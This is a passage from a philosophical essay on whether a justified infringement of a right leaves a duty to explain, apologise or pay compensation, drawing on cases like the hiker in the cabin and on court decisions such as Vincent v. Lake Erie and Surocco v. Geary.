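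Bruno nevertheless holds that Rayan has a right that Sam not read it, and that Sam infringes this right. When Sam discovers the trick, he will owe her an explanation. Similarly, suppose pranksters have switched the signs, and a man breaks into a cabin that he wrongly believes he has just bought. He owes the real owner an explanation and, plausibly, payment for the damage. If she had recently sold the cabin to a third person, or had acquired it illicitly, he would owe her neither.

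Bruno argues that a right can be useful even if it gives nobody a reason to respect it, because its holder can still demand that people respect it. If Rayan sees Sam on her security camera, she can tell him over the intercom to stop reading. He may be baffled, but her demand gives him new evidence that something is wrong, and he must at least find out more before he reads on. Bruno contrasts this with a demand that Sam stop reading a magazine article about her appearance on a reality show. That demand might also startle him into stopping, but if he looked into it, he would not discover that she had any right to stop him.

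Bruno admits that what Sam owes afterwards depends on his evidence too. Until Sam learns about the trick, he does not have to explain anything. But Rayan may demand an explanation before then, and the demand will give Sam a reason to investigate.

The hiker in the blizzard, by contrast, knew that the cabin belonged to somebody else, so the owner's right did give him a reason to stay out. Bruno argues that what people owe afterwards does not have to come from a reason that was outweighed. That is a problem for Shafer-Landau's reply, since Sam sees no conflict between reasons when he opens the diary after the impersonation.

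A specificationist, however, can easily deal with such mistakes without building an exception for them into the right. She can say that Rayan had a right that Sam not read the diary without her consent, that he violated it, and that he has a complete excuse. He then owes Rayan an explanation simply because he did something he had a duty not to do. Only a specificationist who accepts perspectivism has to say that his act was permissible and that the right therefore did not cover it. So these cases show that people can owe an explanation without being at fault, but the cases are evidence for permissible infringement only if perspectivism is true.

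### Apologising for a permissible act

When people apologise, they usually admit that they acted wrongly, say they regret it, and imply they will try not to do it again. The hiker can't honestly do all of this, because he didn't act wrongly and should do the same again in another blizzard.

A sincere apology can contain very little. In an earlier post, *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 2*, Frederick describes a burglar who breaks into houses for excitement, always compensates his victims in full, and sends them an apology, which is sincere because he really is sorry for their discomfort. Frederick's point is that burglary for fun is still wrong, however generous the amends. We might also question the apology's worth, because the burglar is not sorry enough to stop. The hiker isn't sorry about his choice either, but he has no reason to be. If he owes the owner an apology, it must be for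 something other than choosing badly.

Frederick suggests an apology. He thinks that one can do someone a wrong without acting wrongly, so the hiker could apologise for wronging the owner and still maintain that he was right to act as he did. Frederick thinks this is clearest when the owner is away and nobody can ask for her consent. If an apology seems too much to expect, he says, the hiker should at least acknowledge that he wronged her, or he will seem to have treated her merely as a means.

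Frederick infers from this that the storm overrode the owner's right but did not annul it. If it had annulled her right, the hiker would not have wronged her by going in and would not owe her amends. The amends are Frederick's main evidence that she still had a right, because he thinks that during the storm she may not exclude the hiker and that her refusing permission does not change what the hiker may do.

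Thomson cannot adopt his explanation without changing her terms, because in her usage the hiker infringed the owner's claim but did not wrong the owner. Someone who follows Thomson could still think the hiker should express regret. But it would be odd for the hiker to apologise to the owner and add, if she asked, that he had not wronged her.

Mark Friedman, one of Frederick's readers, doubts that there is any wrong to acknowledge. He asks in what sense the hiker has wronged the owner if he offers her $1,000 afterwards and she thinks she has gained overall. Frederick replies that she will feel wronged until he pays, and that afterwards she can say he wronged her but has put it right. If she had only a right that nobody use the cabin without paying, she would have to say he never wronged her. Frederick thinks this is false, though he admits that the difference is subtle and that the two views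 can agree about everything people may do.

Bruno takes from Frederick a version of the case in which the hiker pays the owner immediately after breaking in. If the owner had only a right to be paid, the hiker has fully respected it, and Bruno thinks we should regard the whole episode as morally neutral. We do not, because we think he owed her payment for what he had done to her.

Suppose that the hiker settles the money at once by leaving $1,000 on the table with a note that reads "Window, $300. Furniture, $700." The note seems cold, and most owners would feel that he had left something out. He could fix this by adding that he knows it is her cabin, that he was caught in the storm, and that he is sorry he had to come in without asking. A specificationist can agree with all of this, so the case shows that the hiker can owe more than money, but not that the rest must be an apology for infringing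 a right.

Friedman suggests that specificationists could build this extra duty into the right. The owner's right would require anyone who uses her cabin in an emergency to acknowledge what he has done and apologise, as well as pay. A hiker who did all this would not infringe her right. Frederick objects that this invents a new right for every occasion, as he thinks Wellman does with compensation.

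Apologies also raise a difficulty that payments do not. People often pay for things they were entitled to take, such as a meal in a restaurant, so it is not strange to owe money without having wronged anyone. But an apology has to be for something. If the hiker did everything he owed the owner, and she has a right that he apologise, he can reasonably ask what he should apologise for. Telling him that he will violate her right if he doesn't apologise would not answer his question.

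A right to an acknowledgement avoids this difficulty, because on either view the hiker can acknowledge that he used the cabin without the owner's permission and that he would have had no business doing so for a lesser reason. The burglar could not truthfully make the second statement, which is part of why his apologies are worth so little. Requiring the hiker to make both statements would also answer much of Frederick's worry about treating the owner merely as a means, since he would be recognising that the cabin was hers and that his need alone did not make it his.

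Suppose, finally, that Sam had left Rayan a message before he opened the diary, explaining about Riya and the blood group, and that Rayan has heard and believed it by the time she comes home. Nothing is broken and nothing is left to explain. Sam should still mention the diary, and he would naturally say that he is sorry he had to read it. Rayan might answer that this is not enough and that he ought to apologise for wronging her. But whether he owes her that apology is what they disagree about, so she would need some other reason to think he had wronged her.

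## Whether owing compensation shows that a right was infringed

People who think that the cabin owner kept her right throughout the storm usually argue that, since the hiker owes her $1,000, he must have infringed a right of hers. This inference relies on the infringement thesis, the claim that someone owes compensation only if somebody has infringed a right. This thesis is easy to confuse with the compensation thesis, the claim that whoever infringes a right owes its holder compensation for at least some of the resulting cost. In Spafford's version, the infringer is also the only person who acquires this debt.

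Even if every infringement of a right creates a duty to compensate, it doesn't follow that every such duty comes from an infringement. The reverse inference fails too. Suppose a library fines everyone who loses a book or returns one late. Anna's fine doesn't show that she lost a book, because she may have returned one late. Similarly, even if every infringement created a duty to compensate, the hiker might owe compensation for some other reason.

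Soriano defends infringement theorists on the ground that they claim only that an infringement leads to compensation, not the converse. On this defence, a critic who expects to find an infringement behind every debt commits a simple fallacy. The logic is correct, but the defence concedes too much, because Feinberg and Thomson did argue from a debt to an infringement. Without the converse, they could say only that an infringed right is the best explanation of the particular debt, and they would have to compare it with other explanations.

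### The petrol station and the lawn

Shafer-Landau tests the infringement thesis on a driver who fills his car at a petrol station. The driver owes the station's owner for the petrol, but he has infringed none of her rights, since she put the pumps there for people to use. Feinberg's comparison of the hiker's debt to the repayment of a loan raises the same problem for the thesis, because borrowing doesn't infringe anyone's rights.

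An infringement theorist can reply that the $60 is a price. The station's owner offers petrol for sale, the driver accepts by filling his tank, and the debt comes from their bargain. Compensation makes up for a loss that someone never agreed to, and the cabin owner made the hiker no offer. This reply is fair, and it narrows the infringement thesis to losses that people impose on others without their consent, so the petrol station is no longer a counterexample. But if bargains can create debts without infringing a right, we need a reason to think that nothing else can.

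Shafer-Landau mentions one reason the hiker might owe compensation even if he infringed no right. If people could take each other's belongings without asking or paying, the results would be very bad. Owners would brick up their windows and stop leaving firewood, to the next hiker's detriment, and hikers would have no reason to spare the better chairs. A rule that people must pay for what they take would prevent much of this, and it could apply to the hiker whether or not the owner had a right to keep him out. Shafer-Landau isn't a utilitarian about this, but he thinks a non-utilitarian theory could include such a rule, and that defenders of the infringement thesis have not tried to rule this out. The rule doesn't easily explain why the hiker himself must pay, though. A fund paid into by all mountaineers would keep owners just as willing to stock their cabins, even if it did less to discourage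 waste.

He argues against the compensation thesis with a case of trespass. You run across someone's lawn to save a child drowning in the yard next door. If the infringement theory is true, you have infringed the owner's right, but you surely owe him nothing. Soriano's defence doesn't answer this case, because it keeps the claim that the case counts against, that if you infringe a right, you owe compensation.

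Wording the compensation thesis more carefully helps. Spafford states it only for infringements that impose a cost, and you impose none if you leave the lawn as you found it. If you instead trample $40 worth of seedlings, it is no longer obvious that you owe nothing. Thomson distinguishes crossing a meadow from crossing plantings in much the same way.

Thomson allows other exceptions. Suppose she promises a student, Bloggs, that she will be in her office at four, and he stakes his house and car on her being there. If she fails to turn up, she isn't liable for the house, because no reasonable person would have expected him to risk so much. She also thinks that when someone breaks a promise through no fault of his own, this is sometimes a reason for the victim or a third person to bear the loss. So for her, infringing a right creates a duty to compensate only if other things are equal.

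According to Shafer-Landau, this concession ruins the explanation. If only some infringements create debts, further considerations must distinguish the ones that do, and specificationists can appeal to those considerations too.

But the size of a loss, the victim's insurance and the agent's fault may all affect whether an infringement leads to a duty to compensate without being able to create that duty by themselves. Similarly, a dropped match starts a fire only if the grass is dry, but we don't conclude that dry grass explains the fire without the match. The customer who found no bread because the hiker had bought the last loaf is uninsured and innocent, and she has lost her breakfast, but the hiker owes her nothing. Specificationists still need to find something that the cabin owner has and the customer lacks.

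Schauer observes that a state typically pays when it takes someone's land to build a highway, but typically pays nothing when it stops someone from speaking because of a clear and present danger. Perhaps states regularly fail to pay what they owe to the people they silence. But if they owe these people nothing, the compensation thesis may be true only of property. In that case, the infringement of a right would not by itself explain why compensation is owed. Something about ownership would have to explain it, and specificationists could give that explanation too, since they also think that people own things.

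### A right to be paid

Owning something might include a right to its value as well as a right to keep other people away from it. An infringement theorist might insist that the petrol station's owner does have a right that nobody take her petrol without paying. Shafer-Landau replies that this is a specified right, and that a driver who pays doesn't infringe it.

The cabin owner could have a similar right in emergencies, which the political philosopher Gerald Gaus calls a "liability-right" and Wellman calls a compensation right. As Frederick describes Wellman's version, during the storm the owner has a right that the hiker pay her if he uses the cabin, in place of her ordinary property right against him.

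Specificationists do not have to accept such rights. Shafer-Landau notes that their view is compatible with any account of when people owe compensation, including the simple view that people owe it if and only if they have violated a right. On that account, the hiker would owe nothing. But a specificationist who thinks he should pay can use a compensation-right to explain why.

She then needs to explain why the owner has more than a right to payment on ordinary days. Friedman, in his exchange with Frederick, borrows an answer from Nozick. If people could cross one another's boundaries whenever they paid, they would be using each other as means. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and people can't be sure beforehand that they will be able to afford it. Friedman adds that once the furniture is gone, even the owner can't know what she would have accepted for it in advance. He therefore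 restricts the right to payment to rare cases like the blizzard, in which an owner who refused a fair offer would be abusing her right.

Frederick thinks rights of this kind are ad hoc. He compares specificationists to the astronomers who wanted the planets to move round the earth in circles, and who added a smaller circle, or epicycle, whenever an observation didn't fit. Infringement theorists don't need to add another right to explain why the hiker owes compensation. A burglar who breaks the cabin's window owes the owner for it because he infringed her property right, and the hiker owes her for the same reason.

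Friedman replies that specificationists are only applying one idea to different facts: nobody infringes a right by acting permissibly. From this idea we can work out where the owner's right to exclude people ends, but not that she then has a right to payment. Someone could accept the idea and still think that she must bear the loss herself, as she would if lightning had struck the cabin.

So a compensation-right needs its own justification. The best available one comes from holistic specification, which holds that the hiker's survival limits the owner's right only as far as necessary. A right based on this reasoning is not ad hoc, because we can apply it to new cases. For example, if the hiker also burns the fence, he owes the owner for it only if it was hers.

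Frederick's appeal to simplicity is also weaker than it looks. Infringement theorists have to explain why someone who crosses a lawn owes nothing and why Bloggs can't claim the price of his house. To do so, they would need the criteria that Da Silva, in *The Traces Left Behind*, finds largely lacking. Both sides therefore need a list of conditions, which specificationists attach to the right and infringement theorists attach to the debt.

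### The hiker who cannot pay

Even if the hiker has no money and does not expect to have any, surely he may still break the window, because whether people may save their own lives should not depend on how much money they have.

Infringement theorists can easily explain this case by saying that he justifiably infringed the owner's right and now owes $1,000 that he can't pay. Thomson remarks that people who cannot compensate for a loss are not at fault for failing to. If he inherits money in June, he should pay then. His poverty does not affect his permission to enter, because that permission never depended on payment.

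Gaus's liability-right makes the hiker's permission to use the cabin conditional on payment. The owner has a right that the hiker not use the cabin without paying, so a hiker who uses it and never pays has done what he had a duty not to do. For a specificationist, acting against a right is always wrong. The penniless hiker therefore seems to have acted wrongly by saving his life.

The condition also raises a problem about time. Imagine a hiker who had $5,000 when he broke the window in January and meant to pay, but lost everything in February when his bank failed. It would be strange if the bank's failure made it wrong for him to have broken the window. A specificationist can avoid this by saying that the hiker acts against the owner's right only when he fails to pay, and that losing his savings is a complete excuse for not paying.

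That is less convincing if the hiker knows at the door that he will never be able to pay. Someone who orders dinner knowing he can't pay can't use his poverty as an excuse when the bill comes, because he shouldn't have ordered. By the same reasoning, the penniless hiker shouldn't have gone in. The specificationist has to weaken the condition to avoid that conclusion.

Frederick reports that Wellman does so with a "latent compensation right". The hiker may use the cabin without paying, but if he can ever afford to pay, he ought to. Frederick can't take this seriously, but ordinary debts work similarly. A borrower who has no money in March has to repay the loan when he can, and nobody thinks that this requires inventing a special right for his lender.

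The comparison with loans raises a different problem for specificationists. Suppose that by March the hiker has earned $1,000 but needs all of it to feed his children until summer. He could pay the owner now, but he is justified in waiting. We would naturally say that he still owes her the money. But on Shafer-Landau's account of duty, if he may keep the money for now, he has no full duty to hand it over now, so she has no full right to it now. She has only a right that he pay once his children are safe. An infringement theorist will say that she already has a right to the $1,000 and that the children's hunger overrides it.

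Each side can describe the debt in its own terms, just as each can describe the break-in. If the hiker dies in May without paying, infringement theorists will say that he died owing the owner $1,000, while a defender of latent rights will say that he died before he had to pay her anything. The owner is $1,000 poorer either way, and it is hard to think of any further fact about the case that would show who is right. If she had cancelled the debt in April, she would have given something up, but people can also give up conditional rights, as when someone waives an insurance claim before an accident.

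In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu discusses harms for which nobody can fully compensate the victim, such as death, permanent quadriplegia and most of a life spent in prison after a wrongful conviction. Karhu is writing about wrongful conduct, but a justified act can also cause such a harm. If the hiker burned a manuscript on which the owner had worked for twenty years, the hiker could not replace it even after inheriting a fortune. A latent right to full compensation would stay latent for ever, and defenders of every view would have to say what the hiker should do instead.

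### Spafford's blameless wrongdoers

Spafford argues against the compensation thesis with two cases in which someone infringes a right because of misleading evidence. In one, an unforeseeable glitch sends Aggressor an email from Claimholder's account that asks her to do something and gives her permission. We can suppose it asks her to cut down Claimholder's apple tree. Aggressor does so, causing considerable loss to Claimholder, who knew nothing about the email.

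In the other case, Claimholder's identical twin is a mass murderer on a killing spree, and Aggressor has seen the twin's picture on the news. When Claimholder's car breaks down nearby and she walks over to ask for help, Aggressor knocks her unconscious before she can speak.

Spafford argues that the following claims, though all plausible, cannot all be true:

1. Aggressor wrongs Claimholder, because she infringes Claimholder's right.
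2. The compensation thesis is true, so Aggressor alone must make up for at least some of the loss.
3. It would be unfair for Aggressor to bear the costs, and this unfairness rules out any theory of rights on which she must.

We could reject (1) by saying that Claimholder consented or forfeited her right, but she did nothing in the email case and only asked for help in the other. We could also say that her right has an exception for people with misleading evidence. Spafford replies that Aggressor's act would then be permissible, and thinks it plainly isn't. Perspectivists such as Bruno would dispute this.

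The philosopher Renée Jorgensen rejects (3). She grants that it seems unfair to make a careful person pay, but argues that somebody has to bear the loss, and it would be more unfair to leave it with Claimholder. Some people are also more likely than others to have their rights blamelessly infringed. In a society where people take a woman's "You may not" to mean "You may", women who say it will suffer many such losses. If victims had to bear these losses, the same people would bear them repeatedly.

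Jorgensen also thinks having to pay teaches people not to trust bad conventions. Spafford doubts that we know this without evidence, and suggests having to apologise might teach them more, since someone can pay without understanding what she did wrong. The hiker has no such lesson to learn, because he should do the same again.

Spafford's main reply is that Jorgensen overlooks a third option, sharing the loss. If the tree was worth $1,000 and there are only two people, each can bear $500. If two people have blamelessly infringed Claimholder's rights at different times, each of the three can bear a third of every loss, so the losses no longer pile up on her.

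This option comes from luck egalitarianism, a theory of distributive justice on which an inequality is just only if it corresponds to a suitable choice by the person who is worse off. Spafford uses cases about coyotes to explain which choices are suitable. Someone who wrestles a coyote for fun and gets bitten has no claim that other people share her loss. But suppose a woman goes running in a safe part of a city, and a coyote that has just escaped from the zoo bites her. Her choice to run led to the bite, but she could not have foreseen it, and it seems unfair that she ends up worse off than her neighbour.

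Spafford concludes that people lose their claim to an equal share only through costs they are to blame for, and that nobody is to blame for costs they couldn't have foreseen. Aggressor is like the runner, so she should not have to bear the loss alone. This form of luck egalitarianism is therefore incompatible with the compensation thesis, which Spafford gives up.

As Spafford admits, libertarians and others who reject luck egalitarianism will not mind the incompatibility. Aggressor could also probably foresee the costs, since anyone who knocks a woman unconscious expects to hurt her. But Aggressor could not foresee that the woman was innocent, and hence that anybody would owe compensation for the injury. Still, making Aggressor pay for everything seems harsh, and we do not need a whole theory of distributive justice to think that the two women should share the cost.

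Thomson might agree, since she allows that a lack of fault can affect who should pay. Spafford acknowledges that Thomson escapes the trilemma in this way, but complains that neither she nor Frederick gives a principled reason for the exception.

### Whether the argument reaches the hiker

The hiker is blameless too. Spafford assumes that people are blameless if the evidence they have, and any further evidence they should have gathered, suggests that what they are doing is permissible. The hiker's evidence suggests that burning the furniture is permissible, and it is. But nobody has misled him, and he knows that he is burning someone else's furniture to save himself. Few people think it unfair to make him pay for it. If it is unfair to make Aggressor pay for the apple tree, it must be because the email deceived her, not merely because she is blameless. The trilemma therefore gives little reason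 to think that the hiker owes nothing.

The egalitarian argument doesn't apply to the hiker in the same way either, because he can foresee the cost. But the theory still implies that he and the owner should share the loss. Spafford starts from the idea that a choice counts against someone if it leaves people with less advantage in total than some other choice she could have made. The hiker's only other choice was to die, which would have been much worse in total, so his choice doesn't count against him. If he and the owner were equally well off before the storm, he pays her $500.

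This compromise looks reasonable only because we have imagined a world with two people. Under Spafford's formula, when a loss of x falls among n equally placed people, each bears x/n. With 1,000 such people, each bears $1 of the owner's $1,000 loss, and the hiker owes no more than an accountant who has never left the city. This differs from insurance against bad weather, because we usually think of insurance as paying a person's debt for him, and here the hiker's debt has disappeared.

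Spafford also says that infringement theorists presuppose the compensation thesis when they treat the hiker's debt as evidence of an infringed right. Strictly speaking, they need the infringement thesis instead. Even if people who act on misleading evidence owe nothing special, the hiker may owe $1,000 because he infringed a right knowingly. Giving up the compensation thesis still weakens their argument somewhat, because the more infringements leave no debt, the less an infringement explains a debt by itself.

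### Why the person who acted should pay

Spafford rejects two explanations of why the infringer is the one who owes compensation. The libertarian philosopher Loren Lomasky argues that the hiker's use of the cabin advances only the hiker's own projects, so it would be inappropriate for the owner to bear the cost. A more general argument is that it seems unfair for one person to benefit from an infringement while the victim pays for it.

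Spafford replies that if luck egalitarianism is true, people have to share their gains too. Suppose that Augmenter and Costbearer each have 20 units of advantage (whatever matters for distributive justice), and that nobody else exists. Augmenter blamelessly infringes Costbearer's right. She gains 10 units and Costbearer loses 4, leaving them with 30 and 16. Under the egalitarian rule, Augmenter first gives Costbearer 4 of the 10 units to make up for the loss. They then split the remaining 6 equally, so each ends up 3 units better off than at the start.

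| What happens after the infringement | Augmenter | Costbearer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody transfers anything | 30 | 16 |
| Augmenter compensates Costbearer in full | 26 | 20 |
| They share gains and losses equally | 23 | 23 |
| They share equally, and Augmenter then pays compensation as well | 19 | 27 |

Under equal sharing, Augmenter gains no more from her act than Costbearer does, so Lomasky's reason for making her compensate Costbearer no longer applies. Spafford thinks a defender of full compensation would have to add another 4 units to Costbearer's share, as in the last row. Augmenter would then be worse off than if she had done nothing, although her act produced a net gain of 6.

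That would be unfair, but a defender of the compensation thesis doesn't have to count the loss twice. When they share equally, Augmenter hands over 7 units, 4 of which already make up for Costbearer's loss. Costbearer gets 3 units more than full compensation would provide, so the example hardly shows that compensation takes too much from Augmenter. Compensation takes more from Augmenter than equal sharing does only if she gains less than Costbearer loses. If Augmenter gains nothing and Costbearer loses 4, full compensation leaves them with 16 and 20, whereas equal sharing leaves them with 18 each.

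The legal philosopher John Gardner has a different explanation, which he calls the continuity thesis. Bus passengers have a duty to pay their fares, partly because the company needs the money to keep running buses. If a passenger forgets to pay, she can no longer fulfil her duty to pay before the ride. But the reason for the duty still applies, and she can still act on it by posting a cheque. Gardner thinks duties to compensate generally arise like this, as the next best way of acting on the original reason.

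Spafford objects that paying money may not serve the reasons behind every duty, so the continuity thesis can't support a compensation thesis that covers every right. Spafford adds that the continuity thesis doesn't explain why this passenger in particular has to pay, since everyone else on the bus also has a reason to keep the company going and a cheque from any of them would be just as useful. If Gardner replies that the passenger has a special reason because she broke her duty, he assumes what he set out to prove.

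The second objection works if the reason behind the duty is that the company should have enough money. But each passenger may instead have a reason to pay for the ride that she herself took, which the others have already done. Similarly, the hiker's reason to leave the furniture alone was that he should not use up the owner's things, rather than that the world should contain as much of her furniture as possible. By paying her, he can come closer to having acted on that reason, which no accountant in the city can do.

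With this change, Gardner's explanation is good, but both sides can use it. A specificationist can say that the storm prevented the hiker's reason from giving him a duty, but that the reason survived and now requires him to pay. This improves on the general idea that outweighed considerations still count, because it explains why he owes the owner and not the bread customer. Infringement theorists will answer, as Kiesewetter would, that a reason specific to him about what he owes her is already the sign of a right.

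### When somebody else benefits

So far, the hiker has broken into the cabin to save his own life. Suppose instead that a skier finds him unconscious outside, breaks in, drags him inside and burns the furniture to keep him alive, again causing a $1,000 loss. If anyone infringed the owner's right, the skier did, but only the hiker benefited.

The compensation thesis implies that the skier owes the owner at least part of the money, whereas Lomasky's principle suggests that the hiker should pay. Spafford uses cases of this kind to show that the principle can't support the thesis, and credits Montague with a similar argument. Thomson suggests that the owner should perhaps contribute when someone acts for a stranger's sake. That would reduce the skier's share, but it doesn't explain why the hiker should pay nothing.

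Perhaps the skier owes the owner, and the hiker owes the skier. If the hiker has $1,000, it makes no difference whether he pays the owner directly or through the skier. But if he is penniless, the skier has to find the money herself, whereas if he had owed it directly to the owner, the owner would be left waiting for payment. It is hard to believe that the skier should lose $1,000 for what she did, though it is not much easier to believe that the owner should.

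If the hiker owes the owner directly, he owes compensation without having infringed anybody's right. This does not refute the infringement thesis, because the skier may have infringed a right. But we could no longer say that people owe compensation because of what they themselves did. A specificationist can say that the owner has a right to payment from anyone whose life her furniture saves. That fits the case, but the specificationist would need a reason to think that the right takes this form, other than that it gives the answer we want.

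Benefit does not reliably show who owes compensation either. If the fire is not enough and the hiker dies, nobody has benefited, but the owner's chairs are still gone. If burning an ugly fence gives the neighbour a better view, the neighbour has benefited but owes nothing. Requiring payment only from the person the skier meant to help is also open to objection, because an unconscious man has no more control over what she means to do than over what she burns.

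Spafford cites Adina Preda's proposal that when someone enforces one person's claim and unavoidably infringes another's, everyone who had a duty to secure the first claim should share the cost of the infringement. If ten people in the valley had a duty to save the hiker and only the skier was near enough, each of them would owe $100. This seems right about the skier, who should not have to pay more just because she was closest. But the proposal works only if the hiker had a claim to be saved, which Thomson denies.

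The table shows who should pay under each of three views. In the last column, any inequality between the people involved is assumed to be due to bad luck.

| Case | Infringement theory with the compensation thesis | Specificationism with a right to payment | Equal sharing, following Spafford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | The driver, because of a bargain and not an infringement | The driver, who infringes a right only if he doesn't pay | The driver pays the price, which leaves no loss to share |
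| Lawn, with no damage | Nobody, since the infringement cost nothing | Nobody, since there was no right against crossing | Nobody, since there is no loss to share |
| Hiker who can pay | The hiker, because he infringed the owner's right | The hiker, because in a storm the owner has a right to payment | Everyone, including the owner |
| Hiker who cannot pay | The hiker, who has an unpaid debt after a permissible act | The hiker, but only once he can pay, or else his entry was wrong | Those who are better off than he is |
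| Misleading email | Aggressor, unless her lack of fault exempts her | Aggressor, if people must pay for violations that they have an excuse for | Aggressor and Claimholder equally |
| Skier who saves the hiker | The skier, who may have a claim against the hiker | The skier or the hiker, depending on how we specify the right | Everyone, including the owner |

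## How the law treats justified takings and damage

Courts have decided many cases like the hiker's, with real money at stake. Their decisions are some evidence about rights, because they record what many careful people thought fair after hearing both sides. They also show which rules can work together. If a legal system has for more than a century forbidden owners to keep out a desperate person but made that person pay for the damage, the two rules can't be incoherent together.

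But legal rights need not match moral ones. A legislature may create a right to payment because it is cheap to administer or encourages people to keep their docks in repair. Judges also have to apply their constitution's wording, even when they think the result is unfair.

### Two docks in a storm

Sylvester Ploof alleged that in November 1904 a sudden storm endangered his sloop while he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children. He said that he tied the sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island, that Putnam's servant untied it, and that the storm then drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. Putnam argued that these allegations, even if true, gave no ground for a lawsuit. The Vermont Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908). It held that necessity can justify an entry that would otherwise be a trespass, especially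 when it saves lives, and that Putnam was answerable for his servant's actions. A jury later found for Ploof, and the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the verdict on a second appeal in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910).

Putnam was much like a cabin owner who pushes the hiker back out into the snow. But nobody claimed that the sloop had damaged the dock, so the judges did not have to decide whether Ploof would have had to pay for any damage.

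That question came up in Duluth a year after Ploof's storm. The steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, at about ten at night, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and was still rising, and no tug could come out to tow the ship away. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that broke or wore through, sometimes with a larger one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), and the jury put the damage at $500.

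In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court explained why the shipping company had to pay. The majority agreed that the captain had shown good judgment and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. But to save the ship, the crew had deliberately held it in a position where it damaged the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the company would have owed nothing. Similarly, a hiker whom an avalanche had swept through the cabin window would not be expected to pay for the damage.

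The majority compared the company to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he can. They also imagined the crew using a valuable cable lying on the dock. The company would surely have to pay for the cable, however urgently the crew needed it.

Two judges dissented. They thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and that people who build docks and contract with ships take the risk of storms. They also saw no reason why the company should owe compensation for replacing the ropes if it would have owed nothing had the first ropes held. This is a good objection to a rule that makes liability depend on replacing the ropes, but the majority's reasoning would seem to apply equally to a crew that chose to leave strong ropes tied all night.

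The majority also cited Ploof's case and said they believed he would have had to pay for any damage to the dock. Schauer points out that the Vermont judges had not held this. They had even cited an old English case in which a passenger threw another passenger's casket off a ferry that was in danger of sinking in a storm. The casket's owner got nothing, because everyone "ought to bear his loss, to safeguard the life of a man". The ferry case is easier to reconcile with the Duluth case than this suggests, because the casket's weight was part of the danger and its owner was one of the forty-seven people who might have drowned. The dock in Duluth threatened nobody, as the Minnesota Supreme Court noted, and its owners gained nothing from the ship's survival.

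### Paying without a right to forbid

Infringement theorists can read the Duluth case straightforwardly, as one in which the company justifiably infringed the dock owners' right and therefore owed them $500. Some legal scholars read it similarly. According to Schauer, Gregory Keating treats the company's act as a wrong that required compensation although it was justified, and John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky hold that the company owed the money because it invaded a property right. George Fletcher, however, questions whether the damage was a wrong.

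The opinion sounds more like specificationism. The judges wrote that the storm had "suspended" the ordinary rules about property. They held that the company owed money because it had used the dock to save something more valuable of its own. This is close to Lomasky's reason for making the hiker pay, and it does not obviously require an infringed right. The judges' example of a starving man who owes money for what he takes only when he can afford it also fits Wellman's latent compensation right. But the storm cannot have suspended the owners' rights altogether, or the cable would have been free for anyone to take.

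The law is clearer in Germany, where a statute covers such cases. Under section 904 of the *German Civil Code*, an owner may not forbid someone to interfere with her property if the interference is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the harm to her. She may then demand compensation for her loss. A German cabin owner could not order the hiker out during the storm, but she could claim her $1,000 in the spring. It is unclear from the section who must pay her, so if a skier had broken in to save the hiker, someone would still have to decide which of them owed the money.

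Section 904 looks very much like a specified right combined with a right to payment. Section 903 lets owners exclude other people only where doing so conflicts with neither the law nor anyone else's rights, so the general right already has an exceptive clause. Although the drafters had every reason to be precise, they told people to compare the two harms instead of listing the emergencies that count. Infringement theorists think we have to make that comparison anyway.

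An infringement theorist can reply that the owner has lost only the power to enforce her right, as in Thomson's flamingo case. But in that case you may still tell your neighbour to stop, whereas the German owner may not forbid the hiker to enter. If Gilbert is right that having a right against someone means having the standing to demand that he respect it, the owner seems to have no right left to exclude the hiker. The infringement theorist could say that she must have one because she is owed compensation, but that would assume the infringement thesis.

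So on its most natural reading, section 904 creates a debt even though no right was infringed. This is good evidence against the view that compensation makes no sense without an infringed right. It is much weaker evidence about the hiker's moral debt, because the legislature may have made a sensible rule without describing what people owed each other before the rule existed.

### When a fire threatens the city

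The shipping company acted to save its own property, which lawyers call private necessity. When someone destroys property to protect the public, lawyers call it public necessity, and the owner has often received no compensation.

On 24 December 1849 a fire was spreading through San Francisco. John Geary, the city's alcalde, or chief magistrate, had a house and store blown up with gunpowder to stop it. The owners, Pascal Surocco and others, were carrying out their goods and could have saved more if nobody had stopped them. The fire reached the site a few minutes later. They sued Geary for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but in 1853 the California Supreme Court reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary*.

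The judges gave several reasons. The house would have burned anyway, and a house that will spread a fire is a nuisance, which people may lawfully remove. If an owner could refuse, one stubborn person might ruin a whole city, and waiting for him to remove his goods could make the demolition useless. The judges also held that the constitutional promise of compensation did not apply, because blowing up a house to stop a fire is not a taking of property for public use. But they said that the legislature could provide for compensation, and hoped that something would be done.

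The judges had to decide only whether Geary was personally liable. It would have been hard on him to pay for a decision he made for the city, just as it is hard on the skier to pay for rescuing the hiker. But the city did not have to pay either. In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1850, the owner of another building blown up in the December fire sued the city. He lost, even though referees had found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed his building. The court recalled that result a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*, when it refused payment for a building that the mayor had ordered men to pull down. So these owners could not recover from either the official or the city, and the fact that Surocco's house was doomed cannot explain all the cases.

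If San Francisco had wanted Surocco's land for a street, it would have had to pay him. Judges have usually explained the difference by saying that a government building a road acquires property for public use, whereas a government fighting a fire only removes a danger. There are practical reasons too, since officials planning a road have time to value the land and find the money, but during a fire they don't, and an official who worried about the bill might hesitate too long. The risk of hesitation is a good reason not to make the official pay personally, but a less convincing reason for the city not to pay later.

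The common-law rule is therefore strangely generous to people who destroy property to protect others, and hard on the owners. Someone who destroys a stranger's house to save his own may have to pay for it. If he destroys it to save the whole town, the owner may get nothing, although her loss is the same and many more people could share the cost. An infringement theorist who infers rights from debts must say either that Surocco's right disappeared although the dock owners' did not, or that San Francisco failed to pay what it owed. A specificationist can say that neither right covered the emergency and that only the dock owners had a further right to payment, but she must explain the difference.

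### Vicki Baker's house

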